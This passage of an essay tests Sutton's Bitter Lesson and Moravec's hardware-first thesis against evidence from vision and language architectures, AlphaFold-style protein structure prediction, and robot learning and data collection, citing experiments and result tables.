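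Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols. He also wants designers to give AI systems some innate structure, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes, because he thinks children start with it. He noted in 2018 that DeepMind's designers had built tree search into their Go programs, rather than having the programs learn it. Sutton would count the same programs as support for his own view, because search is one of his two general methods.

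Marcus's case for hybrids has held up better than his case for innate structure. The AI proofs of late 2026 came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs by explicit logical rules. But language models learned to answer ordinary questions about objects and causes even though their designers didn't build in any representation of either.

Max Welling, a machine learning professor in Amsterdam, argued in 2019 that models based on knowledge of a problem matter most where data is scarce. Researchers studying a rare disease, for example, have data from only a small number of patients and can't generate more the way a Go program does by playing itself. Welling's argument is the easiest of the replies to Sutton to test, because experimenters can vary the amount of data and see when the built-in structure stops helping.

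### Vision with and without convolution

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed convolution almost entirely. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and fed the patches to a nearly unmodified transformer as if they were words. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. At the start of training, the network has no information about which patches are neighbors.

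Trained on the 1.3 million pictures of the ImageNet contest, these vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on Google's private collection of about 300 million pictures, they overtook the convolutional networks and needed between a quarter and a half of the compute to reach the same accuracy. Networks that combined convolution with attention did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", or built-in structure.

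The transformer learned much of what convolution builds in. After training, the numbers that encoded each patch's position reflected the rows and columns of the picture, and some of the attention in the early layers covered only nearby patches. This did not take anything like the many orders of magnitude more computation that Brooks had expected, though it did take far more training pictures.

Welling's point holds when a network learns from ImageNet alone. But a shortage of data for one task matters less if the network can first learn from a large general collection of related data. On 19 further tasks with 1,000 examples each, including medical and satellite images, the largest vision transformer averaged 77.6%, compared with 76.3% for a leading convolutional network that had learned from the same 300 million pictures.

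Many researchers took these results to mean that convolution holds networks back at large scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) cast doubt on this by reporting that modernized convolutional networks matched or outperformed vision transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained purely convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labeled pictures. The table compares the largest NFNet with three vision transformers by ImageNet accuracy and by training time, which Smith and colleagues estimated for the same type of chip.

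| Network | Type | Accuracy | Chip core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison slightly favors the NFNet, because engineers had optimized it for that chip and the transformers were trained on three billion images instead of four billion. Even so, there is no sign that convolution becomes a handicap.

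Smith and colleagues thought their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice of design. The work supports Sutton's conclusion but counts against his third premise, because convolution builds in human knowledge about pictures and had not inhibited further progress at the largest scale anyone had tried. They also limited their claim to "sensibly designed" models, meaning networks that can represent complicated patterns and whose error signals neither die out nor explode. Researchers spent about twenty years learning how to meet the second condition.

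The dispute has since moved to three-dimensional vision. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports an argument by the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann that networks will learn even the geometry of cameras, which engineers have always built in. A reply from a laboratory at Brown University (February 2026) objects that three-dimensional space is a measurable property of the physical world, not a hand-crafted assumption. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether engineers should build three-dimensional space into networks, because the two-dimensional layout of a photograph is just as real and vision transformers learned it from examples.

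### Structure and scaling in language models

In language, the choice of design made a much larger difference. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, for the same number of steps on the same web text. These are the scores for four of the designs on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The column headings give the number of weights in the plain transformer, and the other models were roughly similar in size.

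| Design | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 51.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 55.1 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 58.9 |

The Evolved Transformer, which adds convolutions to attention, was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and three points behind at the largest. A researcher who compared the two only at 60 million weights would have picked the one that did worse at the largest size. The purely convolutional design fell further and further behind. Tay and colleagues argue that this is because most of these tests require a model to relate one passage to another, which convolutions do poorly. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although it wasn't always the best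 at a given size.

This looks like Sutton's pattern, in which an assumption that helps small models (here, that nearby words matter most) hinders large ones. The MLP-Mixer doesn't fit that pattern. It combines words using weights that depend on their positions but not their content, so it arguably assumes less about language than attention does. It still did worst, so having fewer assumptions is evidently not enough. The training settings came from earlier work on transformers, which may have disadvantaged the other designs.

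Recent experiments give mixed evidence on how often design changes the rate at which models improve with scale. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer made better use of its training text than a pure transformer, but their scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that the advantage stays about the same as scale increases. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues made a network effectively deeper as training went on, and the gains increased with compute. Their 7.4-billion-weight model matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 using about a twentieth of the compute, though newer training text may account for part of the difference.

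Both results can be right, since they concern different changes. Neither change puts knowledge of grammar or the world into the model, so neither is the kind of building-in that Sutton warned against.

The clearest exception to Sutton's rule comes from physics. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that when networks predict the forces between atoms, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with compute. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the Bitter Lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express in mathematics. That would explain why built-in structure succeeded for atoms, where the laws of physics don't change when a molecule rotates, and failed for grammar, where most rules have exceptions.

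A computer can also find structure. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed function that each artificial neuron applies to its input with an adjustable curve, and added a second curve to the attention layers. Together the curves have only 128 adjustable numbers. The researchers trained the curves on one kind of text, froze them, and then trained new models with them on the same kind of text or a different kind.

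In more than 6,000 training runs, the tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets of prose, program code and mathematics. Curves tuned for mathematics worked badly for prose. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5% in models trained on a single type of mathematics question, but by 1.3% in a model trained on every type. The models had at most 120 million weights, so the benefit may not hold for larger ones. If it does, Whiteson was right that different assumptions work better for different problems, and Sutton was right that a computer should search for them.

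Built-in structure usually has a drawback as well. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, points out that structure which helps when data is scarce tends to need extra compute, which could instead be used to train a simpler network on more data. The better choice depends on whether data or compute runs out first. Text used to be plentiful compared with compute, which favored general designs. Compute for pretraining now grows much faster than the supply of web text, so structure that saves data should become more valuable to language model developers than it was when Sutton wrote his essay.

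### Sutton on language models

Sutton has serious doubts about large language models, which many people treat as the best example of the Bitter Lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the subject in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton replied that they clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He thinks they learn to imitate what people write and can't learn from the consequences of their own actions while in use. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be one more instance of the lesson.

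In an earlier essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, called for a move from human knowledge to learning by acting in the world, according to The Decoder's summary. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn this way. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic training data "a big mistake" and thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

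Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it by experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into their approach. AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for his view, since it learned Go without training on human games and beat its predecessor.

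The record since then favors Patel. Reasoning models are trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning, and they have proved major theorems. Nobody has built a comparable system without human text. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, so he wouldn't accept the theorems as decisive.

If Sutton is right about language models, his lesson loses the example that persuades most people. The ICLR post explains that the 2019 essay warned researchers against building in their own knowledge of a subject, but did not cover the knowledge that other people had put into the training data. On the narrow interpretation, language models support the lesson, because nobody wrote rules of grammar into GPT-3. If knowledge from text also counts, they are the largest counterexample so far, and Sutton has to rely on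 a forecast that something else will replace them.

The narrow interpretation fits the 2019 essay better, and Sutton partly accepts it. Later in the same interview he said that general methods "have just totally won", and he found the success of language models gratifying for that reason. But the boundary is getting harder to draw, because developers now select training text to raise scores on particular tests, which the ICLR post compares to the old practice of writing patterns by hand. Brooks made a similar point about labels in 2019.

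Sutton also told Patel that deep learning has no automatic method for making networks generalize well, and that when they do, it is because "the researchers did it". So although people quote his essay more often than any other in favor of compute, he thinks a missing method is now an obstacle. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

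### Convolution and attention as software

Convolution and attention refute the strict version of the hardware-bottleneck thesis, in which a faster computer is enough on its own, because people had to invent both. A defender of Brooks could say that they refute the thesis altogether, but Moravec always expected people to write software. A reader of Econlib, commenting on a 2026 article about Sutton, made the same point about the Bitter Lesson, arguing that calling for better learning algorithms doesn't refute it. The thesis should be judged by how long the software took to appear once people could afford the hardware.

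LeCun's group was using convolution more than twenty years before AlexNet. For convolution, then, the idea came well before the hardware it needed, as Moravec would have predicted.

Attention came soon after the hardware it needed. The smaller transformer of 2017 took about seven times as much compute to train as AlexNet. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have trained it in five or six weeks if they had worked as efficiently on it as on AlexNet, so an ordinary laboratory could have afforded to train it from about 2012. The first attention system followed in 2014 and the transformer in 2017, and a delay of two to five years is short enough to count as software following hardware.

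The experiments on structure also help show how much luck this required. In vision, two very different designs reached the same accuracy with about the same compute, so progress did not depend on one discovery, and it was reasonable to expect that somebody would find a design that worked. In language, the convolutional models and the MLP-Mixer fell far behind the transformer. If Bahdanau's and Vaswani's groups had not worked on attention, a good language model could have taken much longer to arrive.

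## Protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system, is probably the best case for designed structure, because its makers built much biology and geometry into the network. Other researchers had already used enormous computing power to simulate protein folding without machine learning, so the case also tests how much a known method gains from better hardware.

The task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape of one protein takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that experimenters had measured the shapes of about 100,000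 unique proteins, while databases held billions of sequences.

Since 1994, researchers have tested their programs in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that nobody has yet published. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable.

### Folding by brute force

In principle, a protein's structure can be computed from physics. A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step typically covers two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. This method is very close to what Moravec meant by a known brute-force solution.

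Folding@home started in 2000, when simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. Its founders split the work into independent pieces and sent them to volunteers' computers. By 2020 the network had reached exascale, or 10^18 operations a second, as *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* reports.

David Shaw's research group took a different approach and built Anton, a supercomputer designed only for molecular dynamics. In 1998, simulating a chain of 36 amino acids for one microsecond, then a record, took two months on a parallel supercomputer, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. By 2010 Anton had simulated a protein for one millisecond, a thousand times as long. In *How fast-folding proteins fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana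 and colleagues then simulated 12 proteins for between 0.1 and 1 millisecond. All 12 repeatedly folded into their measured shapes.

For these proteins, the sufficient reading is nearly right. But the group also needed a good force field, the formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. In a 2011 talk, also titled *How fast folding proteins fold*, Lindorff-Larsen said the group had compared several force fields with experimental data and picked one of the most accurate.

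More computing power can't correct a wrong force field, because a longer simulation will settle more reliably into the wrong shape. Shaw's group tried to improve approximate models of proteins with long simulations in *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations* (2012). *Can molecular dynamics simulations improve the structural accuracy and virtual screening performance of GPCR models?* reports that those models drifted away from the true structures, as did the models in its own simulations, and attributes the drift to a combination of short runs, inaccurate force fields and uncertain measurements.

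John Jumper, who later led the work on AlphaFold 2, co-authored *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010).

### How AlphaFold 2 works

At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Three designed parts of the system matter most here:

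- **Evolutionary alignments.** The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together in the folded protein.
- **Triangle updates.** The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The designers didn't write this rule into the program, but they arranged the calculation so that the entry for A and C draws on the entries for A and B and for B and C.
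- **Geometry-aware attention.** The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid body floating in space. Its attention weights depend on distances between points as well as on learned features, and turning the whole protein around doesn't change them. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that a protein is the same protein upside down.

Jumper and colleagues removed components in turn and found that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy, some of them overlapping. The network has two kinds of triangle update, and versions with only one were still highly accurate, though having both was better. Two large sequence databases overlapped even more. Removing one lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy also fell substantially when the program found fewer than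 about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 added little.

Later work suggests which parts are most useful. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) kept the kind of triangle update that needs less compute and removed both the other kind and attention over the sequence. The resulting network matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3's at several sizes. In *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity in Fully Atomistic De Novo Protein Design* (2025), adding three triangle updates to a protein-design model improved every measure but took a lot of memory.

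### Little compute and expensive data

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, and training it took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the chips' top speed, this comes to 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in the same year. DeepMind trained five final networks, plus an earlier one to produce extra training data. Even six full runs would have taken a seventh of GPT-3's compute.

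The training data, measured structures from the public Protein Data Bank, was far more expensive. If each of the 100,000 unique proteins had taken one researcher six months, the collection would represent 50,000 years of work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work. Cheap computers helped experimenters analyze their measurements, but unlike web text, protein structures were not a by-product of cheap computers.

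Jumper and colleagues think the built-in geometry let the network learn far more efficiently from this limited data, as Welling's argument about scarce data would predict. They also used the earlier network to predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences, and three-quarters of the final networks' training examples came from these predictions.

### Models with less built-in structure

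ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, replaced the alignments with a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. The model learns evolutionary patterns during training, so ESMFold doesn't have to search for related proteins for each prediction. It does better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins with few or no close relatives. But it kept AlphaFold's table of pairs and triangle updates.

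AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, handles geometry more simply than AlphaFold 2. *SeedFold* (2025) describes AlphaFold 3's structure module as a transformer without AlphaFold 2's built-in treatment of rotation and movement. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's designers found no benefit in building this in and trained the model on randomly rotated examples instead. AlphaFold 3 still has triangle updates.

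Apple's SimpleFold (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is built from ordinary transformer blocks, without triangle updates or a table of pairs. It starts with the atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place, guided by a protein language model from the same family as ESMFold's. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples.

Wang and colleagues compared these systems, except AlphaFold 3, on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 test set and 70 harder ones from the 2020 CASP contest. The scores are averages on a scale where 1 means the overall shape matches perfectly.

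| System | Weights, without the language model | Training structures | CAMEO22 | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | Measured, plus 350,000 of its own predictions | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 690 million | Measured, plus 12 million predictions by AlphaFold 2 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, smallest | 100 million | 160,000 measured, 2 million predicted | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, largest | 3 billion | 160,000 measured, 9 million predicted | 0.837 | 0.720 |

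The largest SimpleFold, with more than thirty times as many weights as AlphaFold 2, reached 97% of its score on the easier proteins and 85% on the harder ones. Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, and size helped most on the harder proteins, so the gap might narrow further. But AlphaFold-style networks also improve with size. *SeedFold* surpassed AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, and making the network wider helped more than making it deeper.

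The training data is the main reason to doubt that SimpleFold makes designed structure unnecessary. Less than 2% of the largest model's initial training structures came from experiments. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and ESMFold had learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions. In the final training stage, which used only higher-quality data, more than 60% of the structures were still AlphaFold 2 predictions. When Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-weight version on different amounts of data, its accuracy tended to improve as they added predicted structures.

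SimpleFold is therefore good evidence that a general transformer can represent what AlphaFold 2 learned, but much weaker evidence that one could have learned it from the Protein Data Bank alone. As with small language models that learn from larger ones, the comparison should include the teacher model's design and the compute used to train it.

### Does symmetry change the slope?

A network is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Building this in could shift the scaling curve by a constant factor, or it could change the curve's exponent, in which case the gain would depend on scale.

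Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how rigid objects move and collide. They used training budgets of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and had practically unlimited data. The equivariant network's error was about half as large at every budget. The fitted formulas, with C in FLOP, were:

ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

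The difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, so symmetry shifted the curve without clearly changing its slope. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. The equivariant network's practical advantage is smaller, because it used its chips less efficiently, and runs with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in duration. When data was scarce, training the ordinary transformer on rotated copies for thousands of passes made it as data-efficient as the equivariant network.

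In networks that predict forces between atoms, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the exponent relating error to compute rose from 0.14 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry to 0.40 for the one with the most detailed geometric features. Ten times as much compute would cut the first network's error by 28% and the second's by 60%. Training on rotated copies didn't improve the first network's exponent. The networks differed in other ways too, but the exponent also rose when the researchers added finer geometric features to a single design. They limited each model to what would fit on one graphics processor.

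In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with larger datasets. They trained transformers to predict the energies of molecules and the forces between atoms, with and without hand-designed descriptions of angles and distances. The table gives the error in energy per atom, in thousandths of an electronvolt.

| Network | Training examples | With descriptions | Without |
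|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | 4 million | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| 85 million weights | 4 million | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 35 million weights | 102 million | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 85 million weights | 102 million | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The descriptions helped in the first three cases and slightly hurt in the last. In the last case they still reduced the error in forces, but only from 5.23 to 5.10, and the larger network ran 3.6 times as fast without them. But Qu and colleagues built some physics into every version, such as the rule that moving a whole molecule to another place doesn't change its energy. None of their networks had full rotational symmetry built in, so their test was different from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, and both results could be right.

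In a June 2026 review, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues call it an open question whether such built-in physics remains an advantage at extreme scale. These experiments don't settle the question for proteins either, because the usual test scores depend on alignments or language models as well as geometry.

### Whether faster computers would have been enough

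The reading that treats computing power as sufficient fails for protein structure in general. At exascale, Folding@home performed as many operations in about two hours as AlphaFold 2's training hardware could have performed at full speed over the whole training run. The comparison is a little unfair, because by 2020 Folding@home mainly studied how proteins move, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict. Home computers also couldn't have trained the network together over ordinary internet connections. But a shortage of total computing power clearly wasn't what kept people from predicting structures.

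Hardware was still necessary. At full speed, the 1997 supercomputer would have taken almost 240 years to train AlphaFold 2. In 2005, Blue Gene/L could have done it in less than a year, but its owners would have lacked AlphaFold 2's design and had far fewer sequences and measured structures to train on.

Protein structure prediction also gives little support to the binding reading for the two decades before 2016, when computers became vastly faster but predictions improved slowly. Thompson and colleagues' estimate that compute's share in this field was 87% has the same weakness as their figure for chess.

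The evidence better supports Moravec's weaker claim, that software follows hardware. AlphaFold 2 appeared only three years after the transformer and relied on attention and other ideas from language and vision research, where fast chips had made large networks practical. In that sense the software did follow the hardware, by way of other fields. But faster hardware did not supply the measured structures AlphaFold 2 needed, and the only known way to do without them was to simulate the physics, which required better force fields as well as faster machines.

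## Robots

Robots have improved more slowly than programs that handle text or images, partly for lack of data. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures before DeepMind trained a network on them, but nobody had built up a comparable record of hands and arms at work. Moravec, a roboticist, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on robot vision and predicted in some detail what robots would do at each computer speed.

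### Moravec's ladder and schedule

In 1998 Moravec listed what robot vision programs could do at each computing speed. Most of the dates in this table come from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

| Computer speed | What vision programs could do | When research robots had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line | Until about 1990 |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complicated gray patch | Early 1990s |
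| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | Mid-1990s |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | 2000 |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | After 2000 |

The last row was an extrapolation. Programs that picked parts out of a bin already worked, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a computer a thousand times faster would need about four seconds. McCarthy had asked for this kind of evidence in 1976, a known program whose only problem was that it was slow.

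Moravec's own robots improved greatly as computers got faster. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, controlled by a 1-MIPS mainframe, took five hours to cross 30 meters and blundered every few tens of meters. By 2000 his program could add more than one camera view a second to a detailed three-dimensional map, using 1,000 MIPS. But in 1992 his group had found ways to cut the computation needed for such maps by a factor of a hundred. Without them, the program would have needed about 100,000 MIPS.

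Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots. The dates below are from *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). The speeds are from 2000, by which time he had raised the requirement for the first generation from 1,000 MIPS to 5,000.

| Animal equivalent | MIPS | Dates | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Almost any simple chore, if somebody programs it |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learning from reward and punishment |
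| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearsing tasks in simulation |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec thought engineers could follow the path of animal evolution in small steps, an approach he said "demands no great theories or insights". He still expected a lot of work, with thousands of programmers building the simulators. He was wrong about which methods would matter. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the fads that produce a simple demonstration and then bog down on real problems.

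### Why he thought perception was harder than reasoning

In the early 1970s, programs that proved theorems did about as well as college freshmen, while programs that controlled robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine roboticists could have built to move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

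Moravec used evolution to explain this pattern, which others later named Moravec's paradox. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Deliberate reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. We fail to notice how hard perception is because everybody can do it.

Moravec's paradox has held up well. AI systems now prove major theorems, yet in a 2026 Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to make a robot dog move a beach ball precisely. It had completed the test's programming tasks about twenty times faster than the fastest human team. Moravec's schedule has held up less well, because AI developed abstract reasoning before anyone built a robot that can do almost any simple chore.

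### What robots could do when the hardware arrived

Computers reached the speeds Moravec thought robots would need on his schedule or earlier. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 212-kilometer desert race in 2005, carried six 1.6-GHz processors. Assuming one instruction per clock cycle, their combined speed was about 10,000 MIPS, twice Moravec's figure for a lizard. By 2017, a single V100 graphics processor slightly exceeded his figure for a human, if each of its low-precision operations counts as one instruction. Brooks estimated 2,500 watts for a self-driving car's computers, which is enough to run about eight V100s.

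The robots themselves were late. Moravec found that customers wanted a mobile robot to work for six months between serious mistakes and rejected machines that got lost or fell down stairs after one perfect month. In 2000, the best experimental robots sometimes lasted for days in an office corridor.

Robots now in commercial use mostly do one kind of job each. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) describes two examples. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and people guide the cars remotely when they encounter something unfamiliar. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages in four years. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour. The company has collected 22 years of robot data, and if that covers all the packages, each machine sorts about 500 an hour and drops perhaps one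 in 170. A similar failure rate would be intolerable in a taxi, but a warehouse worker can pick up a dropped package. Both companies combine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning.

More general robots have recently become reliable at a few tasks. Generalist, a robotics company, reported in April 2026 that its model GEN-1 averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, though it says not all the tasks it tried reached 99%. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so with a 99% success rate it would fail about once every 20 minutes. To work nonstop for six months between failures, it would have to fail only once in 1.3 million boxes.

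Humanoid robots are further behind. Scientific American reports that most are still learning from human operators or in simulators. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the language models tested could get a simulated Unitree humanoid to stand up after a fall, even by writing their own control programs.

But progress has been very fast since September 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models, which control robots by writing code, now rank first and second, ahead of models built for robots. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model still completes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and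 $115 of computing. Playground believes that AI laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, but its results can't confirm this.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots need examples that connect what their cameras show to the movements they should make, and web text can't provide them. The traditional way to collect these examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and the position of every joint. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that every recording takes one robot and one operator, and that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

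Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a leading vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset in 2025 contained about one year of data. He wrote that at that pace, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

Companies have since found a faster way to collect data. GEN-1's first stage of training used half a million hours of recordings, or 57 years, from people wearing cheap devices as they worked. By this measure, the gap has shrunk to about 1,750-fold. But these are recordings of people, so the model still needs about an hour of robot data for each task. Most of this data is also private, and the largest open set of robot demonstrations has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of examples as a language model does, so the 100,000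 years is a better measure of the shortage than of the time needed to end it.

The data clearly helps. Generalist's previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the three tasks above with this first stage of training and 19% without it. The later rise to 99% is weaker evidence, because GEN-1 also had more compute and better methods.

Several groups have measured how performance grows with data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that success on a set of robot tasks rose from 71.2% after training on 100 hours of first-person human video to 80.0% after 10,000 hours, with each tenfold increase in video adding about 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly two million hours. The gains were larger in unfamiliar scenes.

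Researchers disagree about whether data is still the main constraint. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion weights, and training sets of 2,500 to 20,000 hours. More data reduced the error more than a larger model did, and models trained on 5,000 hours or less began to memorize their examples. The paper calls the volume of data the primary bottleneck. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), Generalist announced that robotics was no longer limited by data. It had 270,000 hours of data, and its model with one billion weights soon stopped improving while one with seven billion kept improving.

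These results are consistent if the constraint depends on what a laboratory already has. With 20,000 hours of data, a bigger network has too little to learn from, and with 270,000 hours, a small network can't learn everything in the data. Compute also limited Xiaomi, which used only a fifth of its more than 100,000 hours of recordings in these comparisons to stay within its budget.

### Touch and hands

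Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, and video records none of what they detect.

Rodney Brooks argues that deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the argument, but that doesn't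 make him wrong about touch.

The best evidence against him comes from NVIDIA. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, using software to estimate the position of each person's wrists and fingers. They then tested it on a humanoid robot with 22 movable joints in each hand. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The full training method raised the average success rate by 54% compared with a model without this pretraining, and the robot's performance improved steadily with more hours of video. The robot sensed only through three cameras and readings of its own joint positions.

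Video can teach a robot much more about using its fingers than Brooks expected. But the robot also learned from 50 hours of recordings of people wearing motion-tracking gloves, four hours of teleoperation, and up to 100 further demonstrations of each task. None of the tasks shows that the robot could match a person at unfamiliar handwork.

Brooks is probably right that some jobs need better sensors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to push a peg into a hole with different amounts of clearance. They fitted this formula for the number of demonstrations (N) needed to reach a given success rate:

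log N = m / (P − c) + n

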